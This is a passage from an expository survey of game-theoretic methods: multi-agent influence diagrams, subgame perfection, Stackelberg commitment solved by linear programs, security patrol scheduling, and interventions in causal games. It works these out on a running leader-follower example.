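A *relevance graph* shows the results of the test. Its nodes are the decisions, and an arrow runs from one decision to another if the rule at the first is relevant to the rule at the second. (Some papers reverse the arrows.) When the follower sees the leader's action, the graph has one arrow, from the follower to the leader, because the leader has to anticipate the follower's rule. The edge in the MAID points the other way because it represents the follower's information about the leader's action.

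If the relevance graph has no loops, we can start with a decision whose best rule doesn't depend on any other rule, find that best rule, and then treat the decision as a chance node. We then do the same for a decision whose best rule depends only on rules we have already found. In the story of the tree, we find the rule for Bob's call to the doctor, then for the patio, then for the poison, even though Alice decides about the poison first.

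Decisions that form a loop have to be solved together. Koller and Milch put two decisions in the same group if the arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other decisions. The groups never form a loop, so one can find an equilibrium for each group in turn. In the road game, an owner's best rule depends on the rules of the owner across the road and the owner directly to the south, but not on the rule of the owner to the north, whose building is already visible. Each pair of facing plots is therefore a group, and the method starts with the southernmost pair. A program that used this method solved a game with 34 plots in about an hour and 20 minutes. Standard methods would have needed a payoff table with more than 10²⁷ cells for just four plots.

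The savings disappear if all the decisions belong to one group, as they do in the unseen and noisy versions of the running game. Those versions are small enough that the loss doesn't matter. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) tests its algorithms on larger games with only one group, including a road game, and has to use other features of the diagram to solve them.

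Vonk and colleagues find that such models are still rarely used in practice. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) is a recent example. It uses a MAID to choose measures against hybrid attacks, taking the adversary's response into account, and solves the diagram by backward induction.

### More subgames than in the tree

Koller and Milch looked for Nash equilibria, which can rest on threats that nobody would carry out. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, defined subgames for MAIDs to rule out such threats. Roughly, a subgame is a part of the diagram that contains everything relevant to the decisions inside it. In their example, two taxis choose between an expensive and a cheap hotel, and the second taxi sees where the first one stops. If the second taxi's policy is to go to the expensive hotel regardless,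 the first does best to take the cheap one, and the second gets 5 instead of 3. This is one of three Nash equilibria without randomisation, but it is not subgame perfect, because if the first taxi did stop at the expensive hotel, the second would earn 2 by joining it and 3 by going to the cheap one.

In that game the tree and the diagram have matching subgames, but a diagram can have more subgames than its tree. Suppose we add weather to the running game, and T lowers the leader's payoff by 0.1 on wet days. The leader sees the weather, while the follower sees only the leader's action. The weather doesn't affect the follower's payoff. In the tree, the follower can't tell "wet, then B" from "dry, then B". These two nodes share an information set, so neither can start a subgame, and the same is true after T. The tree therefore has no subgame except the whole game, and "always L" is part of a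 subgame perfect equilibrium in which the leader plays T in any weather.

The diagram has no edge from the weather to the follower's decision or payoff, so the follower's decision still forms a subgame for each of the leader's actions. L is not a best response in the subgame after B. Subgame perfection therefore rules out the threat in the diagram, although it allowed the threat in the tree.

### What players have to remember

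Koller and Milch's proof that their method finds an equilibrium assumes *perfect recall*, meaning players never forget their own earlier actions and observations. A weaker condition, *sufficient recall*, guarantees that an equilibrium exists. It requires that the relevance graph have no loops among any single player's decisions, but allows loops between different players. In all three versions of the running game, each player decides only once, so the condition holds.

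Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, show what can go wrong when a player forgets his own earlier move. In one of their games, two players play matching pennies, but one of them has to submit a move in advance and confirm it on the day. He loses if the two moves differ, and on the day he can't remember what he submitted. If he tosses a coin both times, the moves differ half the time. Whatever the opponent's policy, he does worse by randomising than by picking the better side and choosing it for certain both times. But then the opponent can predict his choice and beat him, after which he would want to switch sides, so no pair of policies is stable.

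The difficulty comes from how he randomises. A policy in a MAID randomises separately at each decision. If he could toss one coin beforehand and let it determine both moves, the moves would always match and the opponent could not predict them. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium when players can randomly draw a complete plan at the start in this way. Fox and colleagues add that if the whole relevance graph has no loops, even between players, there is an equilibrium without randomisation, as in the running game with a visible action.

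Some players don't remember whether they have already made a decision. In a well-known example, a driver passes two identical exits and can't tell which one she is at. She gets 0 for taking the first, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both. If she draws a plan at random in advance, she does the same thing at both exits, so she can't expect more than 1. She can do better by drawing separately at each exit she comes to. If she leaves with probability one third each time, she expects ⅔ × ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × ⅔ × 1 = 4/3.

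A forgetful player can use different rules for two decisions, while an absent-minded player must use the same rule for both. An ordinary MAID looks the same in either case, and the difference appears only when the diagram has nodes for the rules themselves.

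## Finding the best action or policy to commit to

In the running game, when the follower sees the leader's action, the leader plays B and gets 3. The leader can get more if the follower sees its policy but not the random draw that turns the policy into an action. Suppose the leader announces that a fair coin will decide between T and B, and keeps the result hidden until the follower has chosen. The follower expects ½ from L and 1 from R, so it plays R. The leader then gets 4 or 3 with equal probability, which averages 3.5.

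The leader would like to play T even more often, but if it plays T too often, the follower switches to L. The problem is to find the best policy that keeps the follower playing R, and to check that no policy that leads the follower to play L is better.

### One linear program for each reply

The leader's payoff climbs steadily as it raises *p*, the probability of T, and then drops when the follower changes its reply. This drop makes the payoff hard to maximise directly. In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method that avoids the problem by considering the follower's actions one at a time. For each action, the leader looks only at policies to which that action is a best response and finds the one with the highest payoff for itself. It then chooses the best of these policies.

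Each of these smaller problems is a *linear program*, meaning that the quantity to maximise and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are the probabilities *p*(*a*) that the leader gives to each of its actions *a*. Letchford writes out the program for a follower action *f*. In words, it is:

- Maximise the sum of *p*(*a*) × (leader's payoff from *a* and *f*).
- For every other follower action *g*, the sum of *p*(*a*) × (follower's payoff from *a* and *f*) must be at least the sum of *p*(*a*) × (follower's payoff from *a* and *g*).
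- The probabilities must add up to 1, and none may be negative.

The running game has only one unknown, so we can solve both programs by hand. For L, the leader maximises 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*, with *p* at least 2/3 so that L is a best response. The maximum is 2, at *p* = 1. For R, the leader maximises 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*, with *p* at most 2/3. The maximum is 11/3, or about 3.67, at *p* = 2/3. This is the higher of the two values, so the leader commits to playing T with probability 2/3.

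| What the follower sees | Leader's choice | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | T | 2 | 1 |
| The action | B | 3 | 2 |
| The policy, but not the draw | T with probability 2/3 | 11/3 | 2/3 |

The value of commitment is 1 for an action and 5/3 for a policy. Committing to an action helps both players, but committing to a policy leaves the follower worse off than if it had seen nothing.

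The leader can exploit a higher follower payoff at BR by playing T more often. In the original version of the game, where the follower gets 1 at BR instead of 2, the leader can play T at most half the time if the follower is still to play R, and the leader gets 3.5. If the follower got 9 at BR, the leader could play T nine times in ten. The leader would then get 3.9 and the follower only 0.9.

A game tree is of little use for this calculation, because the leader's first node has a branch for every number between 0 and 1. One could list only policies whose probabilities are whole hundredths, but the best of these in the running game is 0.66, which falls slightly short of the optimum. The list also grows very fast with the number of actions. By a formula that Conitzer gives, a leader with ten actions would have about 4.3 trillion such policies. The linear programs give the exact answer, and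 only one is needed for each of the follower's actions.

Computers can solve linear programs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player table. For games written as tables, computing the best commitment is therefore easier than computing what happens without one.

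### The tie at two thirds

At *p* = 2/3, the follower expects 2/3 from either action. The calculation assumed that the follower plays R. If it played L instead, the leader would get 5/3, less than without commitment. Most researchers assume that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and call the result a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*.

In this game, the leader doesn't need the follower to break a tie in its favor. At *p* = 0.66, the follower expects 0.68 from R and 0.66 from L, so it prefers R, and the leader gets 3.66. By raising *p* toward 2/3, the leader can get as close to 11/3 as it likes.

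The assumption mainly ensures that a best policy exists. If the follower played L at the tie, the leader could improve on any *p* below 2/3 by moving slightly closer to 2/3, and so would have no best choice. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives an example from network defence, in which a defender who expects ties to go against it has no policy that reaches the upper limit on its payoff. In the infinite tree, the follower plays R at the tie in the only subgame perfect equilibrium, because with any other reply there the leader would have no best response.

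A small adjustment works only if some policy makes the desired reply strictly better for the follower than the others. If two of the follower's actions always give it the same payoff, no change to the leader's policy can break the tie.

Small adjustments also give the follower only a small reason to comply. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, prove that in most non-zero-sum games, an optimal randomised commitment stops being reliable if the follower's view of the policy is even slightly inaccurate. A later section covers followers who must estimate the policy from what they have seen.

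### If the follower also sees the draw

Randomising helps the leader only if the follower can't see the draw before choosing. If it can, it plays L after T and R after B. The leader's expected payoff is then 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*, which is highest at *p* = 0, so the leader should always play B.

In every game, if the follower sees the draw, the leader can't do better by randomizing than by committing to its best single action, because its payoff is an average of what it would get by committing to each action separately, and an average can't exceed its largest term. When the draw is hidden, the leader benefits because R remains the follower's best reply to the mixture even when T is the more likely action.

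The leader also has to obey the draw. When the draw is B, the leader would get 4 instead of 3 by playing T anyway. A follower who expects this would treat the announced policy as *p* = 1 and play L. Committing to a policy requires more trust than committing to an action, because the follower can't tell from a single play of T whether the leader obeyed the draw.

### Comparing commitment with equilibrium

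Commitment helps the leader in the running game, but a visible action can also hurt it, as in matching pennies. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) show that commitment can't hurt the leader when it commits to a policy. In the two-player games they study, the leader can commit to any mixture of its actions, and the follower best-responds to that mixture. Their main result is that the leader's equilibrium payoffs with commitment are, as a set, at least as high as its Nash equilibrium payoffs when choices are unseen.

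If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, a leader that can commit to a policy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game where the follower doesn't see the leader's policy. The leader can commit to its own policy from that equilibrium, and every action the follower might have played there is still a best response. The follower picks the best response that the leader likes most, so the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff. It may do better by committing to a different policy.

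The theorem needs the words "as a set" because the follower may face ties that the leader can't break. Suppose the follower chooses between two doors and is indifferent between them whatever the leader does, while the leader gets 5 from the left door and 0 from the right. The leader's equilibrium payoff can then be anything from 0 to 5, with or without commitment, so a leader could get 5 without committing and 0 after committing. The theorem compares the full ranges of payoffs with and without commitment, which are the same here.

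The result also covers *correlated equilibria*, in which a mediator draws a cell of the table at random and privately tells each player which action to take, and neither player can gain by disobeying. Conitzer explains the comparison with a single linear program that he and Dmytro Korzhyk published in 2011. Its unknowns are the probabilities of the cells, and its only constraints on behaviour ensure that the follower is willing to obey.

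In the running game, a follower told to play R obeys if the probability of TR is at most twice that of BR. A follower told to play L obeys if the probability of TL is at least twice that of BL. The leader's best choice within these limits is TR with probability 2/3 and BR with probability 1/3, the policy we already found.

A correlated equilibrium must meet the same constraints and also make the leader willing to obey. Adding constraints can never raise a maximum. Here the leader would never obey an instruction to play B, so the probabilities of BL and BR must both be 0. The follower then won't obey an instruction to play R, which leaves only TL and a payoff of 2.

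The size of the gain depends on the game. Letchford's thesis measures it as the ratio of the leader's payoff with commitment to the payoff without it. This ratio changes if we add a constant to the leader's payoffs. In the running game, the ratio for committing to a policy is 11/3 to 2, or about 1.8. If each of the leader's payoffs were lower by 1, the ratio would be about 2.7, but the difference would still be 5/3.

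### Followers whose payoffs are uncertain

When the leader's policy is visible, the follower needs to know only its own payoffs, but the leader has to know the follower's. Even a small mistake can hurt the leader. Suppose the leader commits to *p* = 0.66, thinking that the follower's payoff at BR is 2, when it is actually 1.9. The follower then expects about 0.65 from R and 0.66 from L, so it plays L, and the leader gets 1.66, less than it would have got without committing. Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem does not cover a leader who misjudges the follower.

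A leader who is unsure of the follower's payoffs can plan for several *types* of follower, each with its own payoffs. Suppose that one type gets 2 at BR and plays R as long as *p* is at most 2/3, while a second type gets 1 there and plays R only as long as *p* is at most ½. At *p* = ½, both types play R and the leader gets 3.5. At *p* = 2/3, the leader gets 11/3 from the first type but only 5/3 from the second. If the second type has probability *w*, the leader's average at *p* = 2/3 is 11/3 − 2*w*. This is below 3.5 when *w* is more than 1/12, so even a modest chance of meeting the second type makes the more cautious *p* = ½ the better choice.

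The calculation is easy with two types, but it grows quickly as the number of types increases. The leader has to solve a separate linear program for every combination of replies, with one reply per type. With ten types and five actions each, there are almost ten million combinations.

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is *NP-hard*. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would also give polynomial-time methods for a huge class of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing. Researchers often use mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some unknowns must be whole numbers. These avoid listing all the combinations but can still take too long on large games.

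Approximate answers are also hard to get. Letchford and his colleagues found a polynomial-time method for cases where the leader knows how likely each type is. Its guarantee weakens as the number of types grows, and they proved that no polynomial-time method can give a better one unless all problems in that class are easy. For example, suppose that no payoff is negative and there are ten types. At least one type must contribute a tenth or more of the leader's best possible average. The leader can therefore plan for each type as if the others didn't exist, keep the best of the ten plans, and get at least a tenth of that average. If the leader instead wants the best result against the worst possible type, even a weak guarantee of this sort is impossible.

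Recent work has looked for conditions that make the problem easier. In *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025), the leader plays many rounds and sees information that helps predict the follower's type. It predicts a type and solves the ordinary linear programs as if the prediction were correct. If the predictions can be learned efficiently, the method runs in polynomial time, and the leader's average loss from wrong predictions shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

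*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) studies a leader who faces several followers at once and doesn't know how common each type of follower is. Five followers with ten possible types each have 100,000 combinations of types. If the types are independent and the leader sees them after each round, how fast the leader learns depends on the 50 pairs of follower and type rather than on the 100,000 combinations, so it needs fewer rounds. The running time still grows exponentially with the number of leader actions.

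A leader who meets the same follower repeatedly can also adjust its policy as it learns the follower's type. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) gives an example where all of the leader's gain comes from this learning, and commitment would add nothing if the leader knew the type from the start. But a plan has to cover every sequence of actions the follower might take, so its size grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper's exact method, a mixed-integer program, is meant for small games.

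The linear programs assume that players care only about average payoffs. Sinha (2026) proves in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* that finding even an approximately optimal commitment is NP-hard when the environment is uncertain and players give extra weight to bad outcomes.

### More players and longer games

With a third player, the problem is NP-hard even if the leader knows everyone's payoffs. The leader has to predict how the other two will respond to each other as well as to its policy, and fixing one follower's action does not determine the other's.

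In games with several stages, the leader can also commit in advance to how it will react to the follower. Suppose that in the running game the follower acts first and the leader sees the action, but the leader has already committed to playing B after L and to playing T with probability 0.99 after R. The follower gets 0 from L and expects 0.02 from R, so it plays R. The leader then expects 3.99, which is more than the 11/3 from before.

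Backward induction would not find this rule, because once the follower has played L, the leader would prefer T, which gives it 2 instead of 1. The threat to play B is useful only because the leader has given up the option to reconsider. A method for finding the best commitment therefore has to track all the outcomes the leader could bring about at each point of the tree, including those it would regret.

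Letchford and Conitzer showed in 2010 that a leader can find its best randomised commitment in a game tree in polynomial time if two players take turns, see every earlier action and face no chance events. Adding chance events, a third player or hidden actions makes the problem NP-hard. It is also NP-hard if different sequences of actions can lead to the same position, although a leader who doesn't randomise can still find its best commitment quickly in that case.

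Bošanský and colleagues later improved some of these methods and studied a leader who can also send signals. Such a leader draws a plan at random, privately recommends an action to the follower at each of the follower's decisions, and commits to punishing it for disobeying. For two-player trees, their results and the earlier ones are:

| Type of game | Leader randomises without signals | Leader also sends signals |
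|---|---|---|
| Players take turns, no chance events | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Players take turns, with chance events | NP-hard, but easy to approximate | Polynomial |
| Some simultaneous choices, no chance events | NP-hard | Polynomial |

"Easy to approximate" means that the leader can get within any chosen margin of error in time that grows polynomially as the margin shrinks.

Signals can also raise the leader's payoff. In an example from Bošanský and colleagues, the follower can leave the game at the start with a payoff of 2. If it stays, the leader can steer it to an outcome that gives the leader 2 and the follower 1, or to one that gives the leader 1 and the follower 3. The leader prefers the first, but the follower would leave if it expected only 1. Without signals, the leader must therefore choose the second outcome and gets 1. With signals, it can toss a coin to choose between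 the two after the follower has decided to stay. The follower then expects 2, the same as it could get by leaving, and the leader expects 1.5.

In a one-shot game with two players, by contrast, the leader gains nothing by sending signals. Conitzer and Korzhyk proved that the leader always has an optimal plan in which it sends the same recommendation every time, and such a plan is an ordinary randomised policy.

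### Scheduling patrols

Security work drove much of this research. A police force can't guard everything, and an attacker who watches a fixed rota can learn where the gaps are. In the usual model, the defender commits to a randomised schedule, and the attacker picks a target knowing the probabilities but not the schedule for the day. ARMOR, the Los Angeles airport system, used this approach. According to Letchford, the Federal Air Marshal Service began using a similar system, IRIS, for international flights in 2009, and the Coast Guard adopted one called PROTECT for patrols of the port of Boston in 2011.

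These systems need payoff estimates before they can compute a schedule. Bošanský and colleagues give the example of the attacker's reward for destroying a section of an airport. The schedule is optimal only for those estimates, and in the running game a small error can greatly reduce the leader's payoff when the follower is nearly indifferent between actions.

The number of possible schedules is another obstacle. There are more than ten billion ways to place ten guards at 50 locations, and the basic linear program has one unknown for each. A common shortcut is to first compute the probability of covering each location, which takes only 50 unknowns, and then look for a lottery over complete schedules that produces those probabilities.

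Sometimes no such lottery exists. Imagine two separate triangular blocks and three patrols, each of which can cover two neighbouring corners of one block. Covering all three corners of a block takes two patrols, which leaves only one for the other block. At least one corner is therefore always unguarded, even though the averages allow full coverage of all six corners, because three patrols can cover two corners each. Letchford identified some kinds of patrol route for which a suitable lottery always exists, and others for which it may not. For most of the second kind, finding the best commitment is NP-hard.

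The shortcut also works in some commercial problems. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (2026) studies a zero-sum contest between two firms, each of which chooses a complete assignment. Because the game is zero-sum, the best policy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium policy. One linear program gives the probabilities of the individual pairings, and a standard theorem shows how to convert them into a lottery over complete assignments.

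### When the two kinds of patrol plan coincide

Security games are usually not zero-sum, since an attacker may value a target differently from its defender. Yet the commitment plan is often an equilibrium plan in these games too. Suppose one guard can protect either an airport's terminal or its car park. An attacker gains 3 from hitting an unguarded terminal, 1 from hitting an unguarded car park, and 0 from hitting a guarded target. The defender loses 4 from any successful attack.

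If the guard is at the terminal with probability *c*, the attacker expects 3(1 − *c*) from attacking the terminal and *c* from attacking the car park. These are equal at *c* = ¾. The defender does best by committing to *c* = ¾, or slightly less so that the attacker strictly prefers the terminal. The attacker then attacks the terminal, although it is better guarded, and the defender's expected loss is 4 × ¼ = 1.

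When the attacker can't see the plan, the only equilibrium has the same *c* as with commitment. If *c* were higher or lower, the attacker would always choose one target, and the defender would want to move the guard there. In equilibrium, the attacker chooses each target with probability 1/2, so the defender has no reason to change the plan. The two models therefore recommend the same plan, but the defender expects to lose 2 when the plan is hidden and only 1 with commitment, because a visible plan can lead the attacker to choose the terminal.

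Korzhyk and his co-authors proved in 2011 that this agreement holds for a large class of security games. As Conitzer reports the result, every optimal commitment for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium policy if any patrol that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it. The equilibria of these games are also *interchangeable*, meaning that a defender's policy from one equilibrium and an attacker's policy from another always form an equilibrium. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the attacker has in mind. A defender who is unsure whether anyone has been watching can use the optimal commitment either way.

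The condition fails, for example, when a patrol has to drive past one target to reach another and so can't leave the first uncovered. The result also assumes that the attacker hits only one target. Korzhyk and his co-authors showed that when an attacker can hit several, the two kinds of plan can differ. They also showed that computing the best commitment is then NP-hard, while a polynomial-time algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium.

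The same reversal may occur when the defender is unsure which type of attacker it faces. *Open problem* (2026), a note on simple security games, reports a proof that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in this case. It also reports an algorithm for finding equilibria that seems fast, though nobody has proved that it always runs in polynomial time. The note credits an AI model, ChatGPT-6 Astra, with observing that the equilibria appear to be interchangeable here too, except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs.

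## Drawing when policies are fixed and who sees them

In the running game, a follower who knows that the leader will play T with probability 2/3, but not which action was drawn, plays R, and the leader gets 11/3. A follower who has to guess the leader's policy plays L, and the leader gets 2. The MAID is the same in both cases. Neither follower observes the leader's action, so no edge joins the two decisions, and the diagram has no node for the leader's policy, so it can't show that the first follower knows it.

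Hammond and colleagues add such nodes to form a *mechanised graph*. The graph shows which policies a player considers when choosing its own. It also distinguishes changes players can adapt to from changes they learn of too late to adapt.

### Building the graph

We start from the MAID for unseen choices and add to it in three steps:

1. For each decision, add a node whose value is the decision rule, with an edge into the decision. Each player in the running game decides only once, so the rule is the player's whole policy.
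2. For each chance node and payoff node, add a node whose value is the table of probabilities or payoffs, with an edge into the node that uses it.
3. Draw an edge into each rule from every other new node that the player takes into account when choosing that rule.

After two steps, the graph looks like this, with curly brackets for the new nodes:

```
  {leader's rule}          {follower's rule}
         |                         |
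         v                         v
     [leader]                 [follower]
             \               /
              v             v
         <payoffs of both players>
                    ^
                    |
             {payoff tables}
```

The leader's action is T or B, and the leader's rule is the number *p*. Hammond and colleagues call the new nodes *mechanism variables* because each one determines how an original node gets its value.

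For the third step, it is easier to leave out the original nodes and give each player a separate payoff table:

```
  {leader's payoff table}     {follower's payoff table}
            |                            |
            v                            v
     {leader's rule} <---------> {follower's rule}
```

The double-headed arrow stands for two edges, one in each direction. An edge between two rules means that a player's best rule may depend on the other's, not that anyone has observed anything. This is why the diagram can contain a loop, which a MAID can't. The two dependencies are like a pair of equations with two unknowns, which can have one solution, several or none.

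The third step also needs an assumption about how players choose. Hammond and colleagues write it as a *rationality relation*, which lists the rules a player might choose for each combination of values of the nodes pointing into that player's rule. The relation lists rules because ties can leave a player with more than one to choose from. At *p* = 2/3, the follower's list contains every *q*. If the relations require best responses and each player decides once, the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria. Other relations can describe less careful players, such as one who accepts any rule within some margin of the best.

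No edge runs from the follower's payoff table to the leader's rule. The leader has to predict what the follower will do, but a leader who knows the follower's rule learns nothing more from the follower's payoffs. If the follower's payoff at BR changes, it affects the leader's rule only by changing the follower's rule.

Causal models of things other than players usually assume that mechanisms are independent. If it starts to rain more often, gutters still work as before. But an umbrella seller may change her prices in response, and edges between mechanisms represent reactions like hers.

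### The edge that an empty threat leaves behind

If the follower sees the leader's action, it can simply reply to that action. The edge from the leader's rule to the follower's rule may therefore disappear, depending on the rationality relation.

Under plain best response, the edge stays. The follower's best responses are:

- if the leader is certain to play T, any policy that plays L after T, whatever it does after B;
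- if the leader is certain to play B, any policy that plays R after B, whatever it does after T;
- if the leader might play either, only "L after T, R after B".

The leader's rule is relevant because the list changes with it. Hammond and colleagues prove that this kind of relevance can be tested on the graph. A mechanism matters to a player's rule if it has an open path to the player's later payoffs, given the player's action and observations, or an open path to the observations. The first condition is Koller and Milch's test for strategic relevance. Observing the leader's action blocks the path to the payoffs, but the path to the observations stays open because the leader's rule determines how likely each action is, including whether its probability is zero.

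Subgame perfection requires a good reply even to actions that never happen. The follower's only acceptable policy is then "L after T, R after B", whatever the leader's rule, so the edge from the leader's rule to the follower's disappears. The edge from the follower's rule to the leader's remains. Plain best response has the extra edge because it allows empty threats such as "always L".

### Changes before and after players choose their policies

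An *intervention* is a change to a game from outside. To work out its effects, we need a diagram whose edges stand for causes, so that changing a node can affect only the nodes downstream of it. Hammond and colleagues call a MAID with this property a *causal game*.

Players know about a *pre-policy* intervention when they choose their policies, so we find its effect by changing the game and then solving it. A *post-policy* intervention leaves the players with the policies they chose for the original game, so we solve the game first and then change it. In the mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention changes one of the new nodes, and its effects can spread from rule to rule. A post-policy intervention changes an original node. No edge leads from the original nodes back to the rules, so the rules don't change.

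Hammond and colleagues work through both kinds in their job-market game, where a firm sees whether a worker has a degree but not whether the worker is hard-working or lazy. The two temperaments are equally likely. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. The game has three kinds of Nash equilibrium:

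- No worker goes to university. The firm hires applicants without a degree, and it would hire a graduate with some probability *q*, which can be anything from 0 to 1 because no graduate ever applies. The worker gets 5.
- Lazy workers stay away, and hard workers go half the time. The firm hires every graduate and four fifths of the other applicants. The worker expects 4.
- Every worker goes. The firm hires graduates, and would hire anyone else with a probability of at most 3/5. The worker expects 7/2.

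Now suppose somebody forces the worker to go to university without the firm knowing. The worker pays 3/2 on average for the degree and gets the job with the probability the firm's existing rule gives graduates. In the equilibria where some or all workers go, that probability is 1, and the worker expects 5 − 3/2 = 7/2. In the equilibrium where nobody goes, it is *q*, and the worker expects 5*q* − 3/2. Hammond and colleagues give only the end points, −3/2 and 7/2, but *q* is free, so every value in between is also a possible answer.

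In their pre-policy example, a lottery sends the worker to university with probability one half, regardless of temperament. The firm learns of the lottery before it settles its hiring rule. A degree then gives no information about temperament, so the firm treats all applicants alike. Hiring gives it ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = ½ on average and rejecting gives it −½, so it hires everybody. The worker's expected payoff is 5 − ½ × 3/2 = 17/4. We couldn't have found this outcome by searching the equilibria of the original game, because the worker doesn't follow this lottery in any of them.

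The two examples differ in what happens to the worker as well as in what the firm knows. To isolate the effect of the firm's knowledge, we can work out the other two combinations:

| | Firm doesn't know | Firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Worker always sent to university | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 |
| Lottery decides | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |

In both rows, the worker gets the top of the range if the firm is told about the change. A firm that knows about it hires everyone it expects to see, but a firm that doesn't know may be using a rule for graduates that it never expected to apply.

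Forcing a worker to go to university also differs from learning that a worker went. If we only observe a graduate, we can rule out the equilibrium where nobody goes. In the equilibrium where only some hard workers go, the graduate must be hard-working and gets 5 − 1 = 4. A worker forced to go in that equilibrium might be lazy, and has an expected payoff of only 7/2.

Hammond and colleagues point out that whether a change is pre-policy or post-policy depends on what the players know when they choose their policies, not on the chronology of the game. If a government changes the rules for universities in January and a firm writes its hiring rule in March without having heard, the change is post-policy for that firm. If everyone already expects a change that will take effect next year, it is pre-policy. For the same reason, a move that nobody sees is equivalent to a simultaneous one.

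### Changes that only some players know about

When Schelling's house buyer bets in secret, the seller doesn't know about the bet, so it is pre-policy for one player and post-policy for the other. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, gives a case where both sides have secrets. A worker has another job offer that the firm hasn't heard of, and the firm has a new hiring quota that it hasn't disclosed.

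Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, let each player see any selection of the changes. They build all changes from four *primitive interventions*:

1. Change how an original node gets its value, for example by setting the leader's action to B. This can include adding or removing edges into the node, so letting the follower see the leader's action is also an intervention of this kind.
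2. Change a mechanism node, by fixing a rule or a table or by changing how a player chooses its rule.
3. Add an original node.
4. Remove an original node.

These four are enough to produce any causal intervention. The proof, which Fox's thesis also gives, is to add every node of the new game, remove every node of the old one, and then specify how each player chooses. The list is therefore complete, but a particular change may not have a short description in these terms. It is more useful to break a complicated change into pieces and record who sees each piece.

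To find the outcome, the method sorts the changes into stages, so that for each player there is a stage at which the game looks exactly as that player thinks it does. If one player knows of a change and the next player doesn't, the method undoes the change before the next player's stage. At each stage it does the following:

1. Make the changes that belong to the stage.
2. Solve the game as it now stands.
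3. Fix the rules of the players who will learn nothing more.

The remaining players can still adapt, both to later changes and to the rules already fixed. In Schelling's example, the seller's rule is fixed first, for a game without the bet. The buyer then adapts to the bet and refuses any price above $16,000. If the seller's rule is to hold out for $19,000, there is no sale.

The pseudocode in Fox's thesis fixes the players' rules before making each stage's changes. That order can't be right, because players couldn't adapt to changes they are supposed to see, and the theorem behind the method requires the order given above. The pseudocode also picks one solution at random when a game has several, so a single run for the worker forced to go to university would return one number without showing that the answer is a range.

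### Commitment as a fixed rule

Commitment is one of the applications Mishra and colleagues discuss. We can draw a leader's commitment to a policy as an intervention that fixes the leader's rule. This intervention removes every edge into that rule, because the leader no longer responds to the follower's rule or even to its own payoffs.

Suppose the intervention fixes the leader's rule at "play B". If the follower knows this, it plays R, and the leader gets 3. If the follower doesn't know, it solves the original game, predicts that the leader will play T, and plays L, so the leader gets 1. The leader would get 2 without committing, so committing to B leaves it worse off when the follower doesn't know.

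The leader's expected payoff is 3 + *p* − 2*q*, so the value of commitment has two parts. Without commitment, *p* and *q* are both 1. Fixing the rule at a lower *p* reduces the leader's payoff by 1 − *p*, whether or not anyone sees the rule. If the follower sees it and switches from L to R, *q* falls to 0 and the leader gains 2.

| Rule fixed at | Cost of being bound | Payoff if unseen | Gain from being seen | Payoff if seen |
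|---|---|---|---|---|
| B for certain | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| T with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 | 2 | 11/3 |

Being bound never helps the leader directly in this game. All of its gain comes from the follower's reaction.

The primitives also include undoing an earlier intervention. If the follower sees the rule being fixed at B, but only the leader knows that somebody has since released it, the follower plays R, the leader plays T, and the leader gets 4. The leader may or may not be bound to B, and the follower may or may not believe that the leader is bound. Each of these four combinations leads to a different cell of the original payoff table.

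### Comparing a seen action with a seen policy

The arrows in the mechanised graphs for the two kinds of commitment point in opposite directions. The table below assumes subgame perfection, and "both ways" describes only what the graph can show.

| Situation | Edge between the decisions | Edge between the rules | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing seen, leader free | None | Both ways | 2 |
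| Action seen, leader free | Leader to follower | Follower's rule to leader's | 3 |
| Rule fixed at B and seen | None | Leader's rule to follower's | 3 |
| Rule fixed at *p* = 2/3 and seen | None | Leader's rule to follower's | 11/3 |
| Action set to B, unseen | None | Both ways | 1 |

If the follower sees the leader's action, it doesn't need to know the leader's rule, but the leader has to anticipate the follower's rule. If the leader's rule is already fixed and the follower knows it but can't see the action, the follower has to choose its own action based on that rule, and the leader has nothing to anticipate.

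The last row shows the hidden commitment as a post-policy intervention on the leader's action. The two rules still respond to each other as they would without the intervention, and the leader's rule is still "play T", but it no longer determines what the leader does. This row and the other three without an edge between the decisions have the same original MAID, although the leader's payoffs in those four rows range from 1 to 11/3.

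Despite the reversed edge, a leader still has to consider the follower when choosing a commitment. Someone had to work out the follower's reply to each *p* before settling on 2/3. The intervention fixes the rule, so this reasoning happens outside the graph, by comparing many interventions and picking the best.

### Drawing the policy as an earlier decision

We can bring that reasoning into the diagram by making the choice of policy a decision of its own:

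```
   [leader's policy] ----------> [follower]
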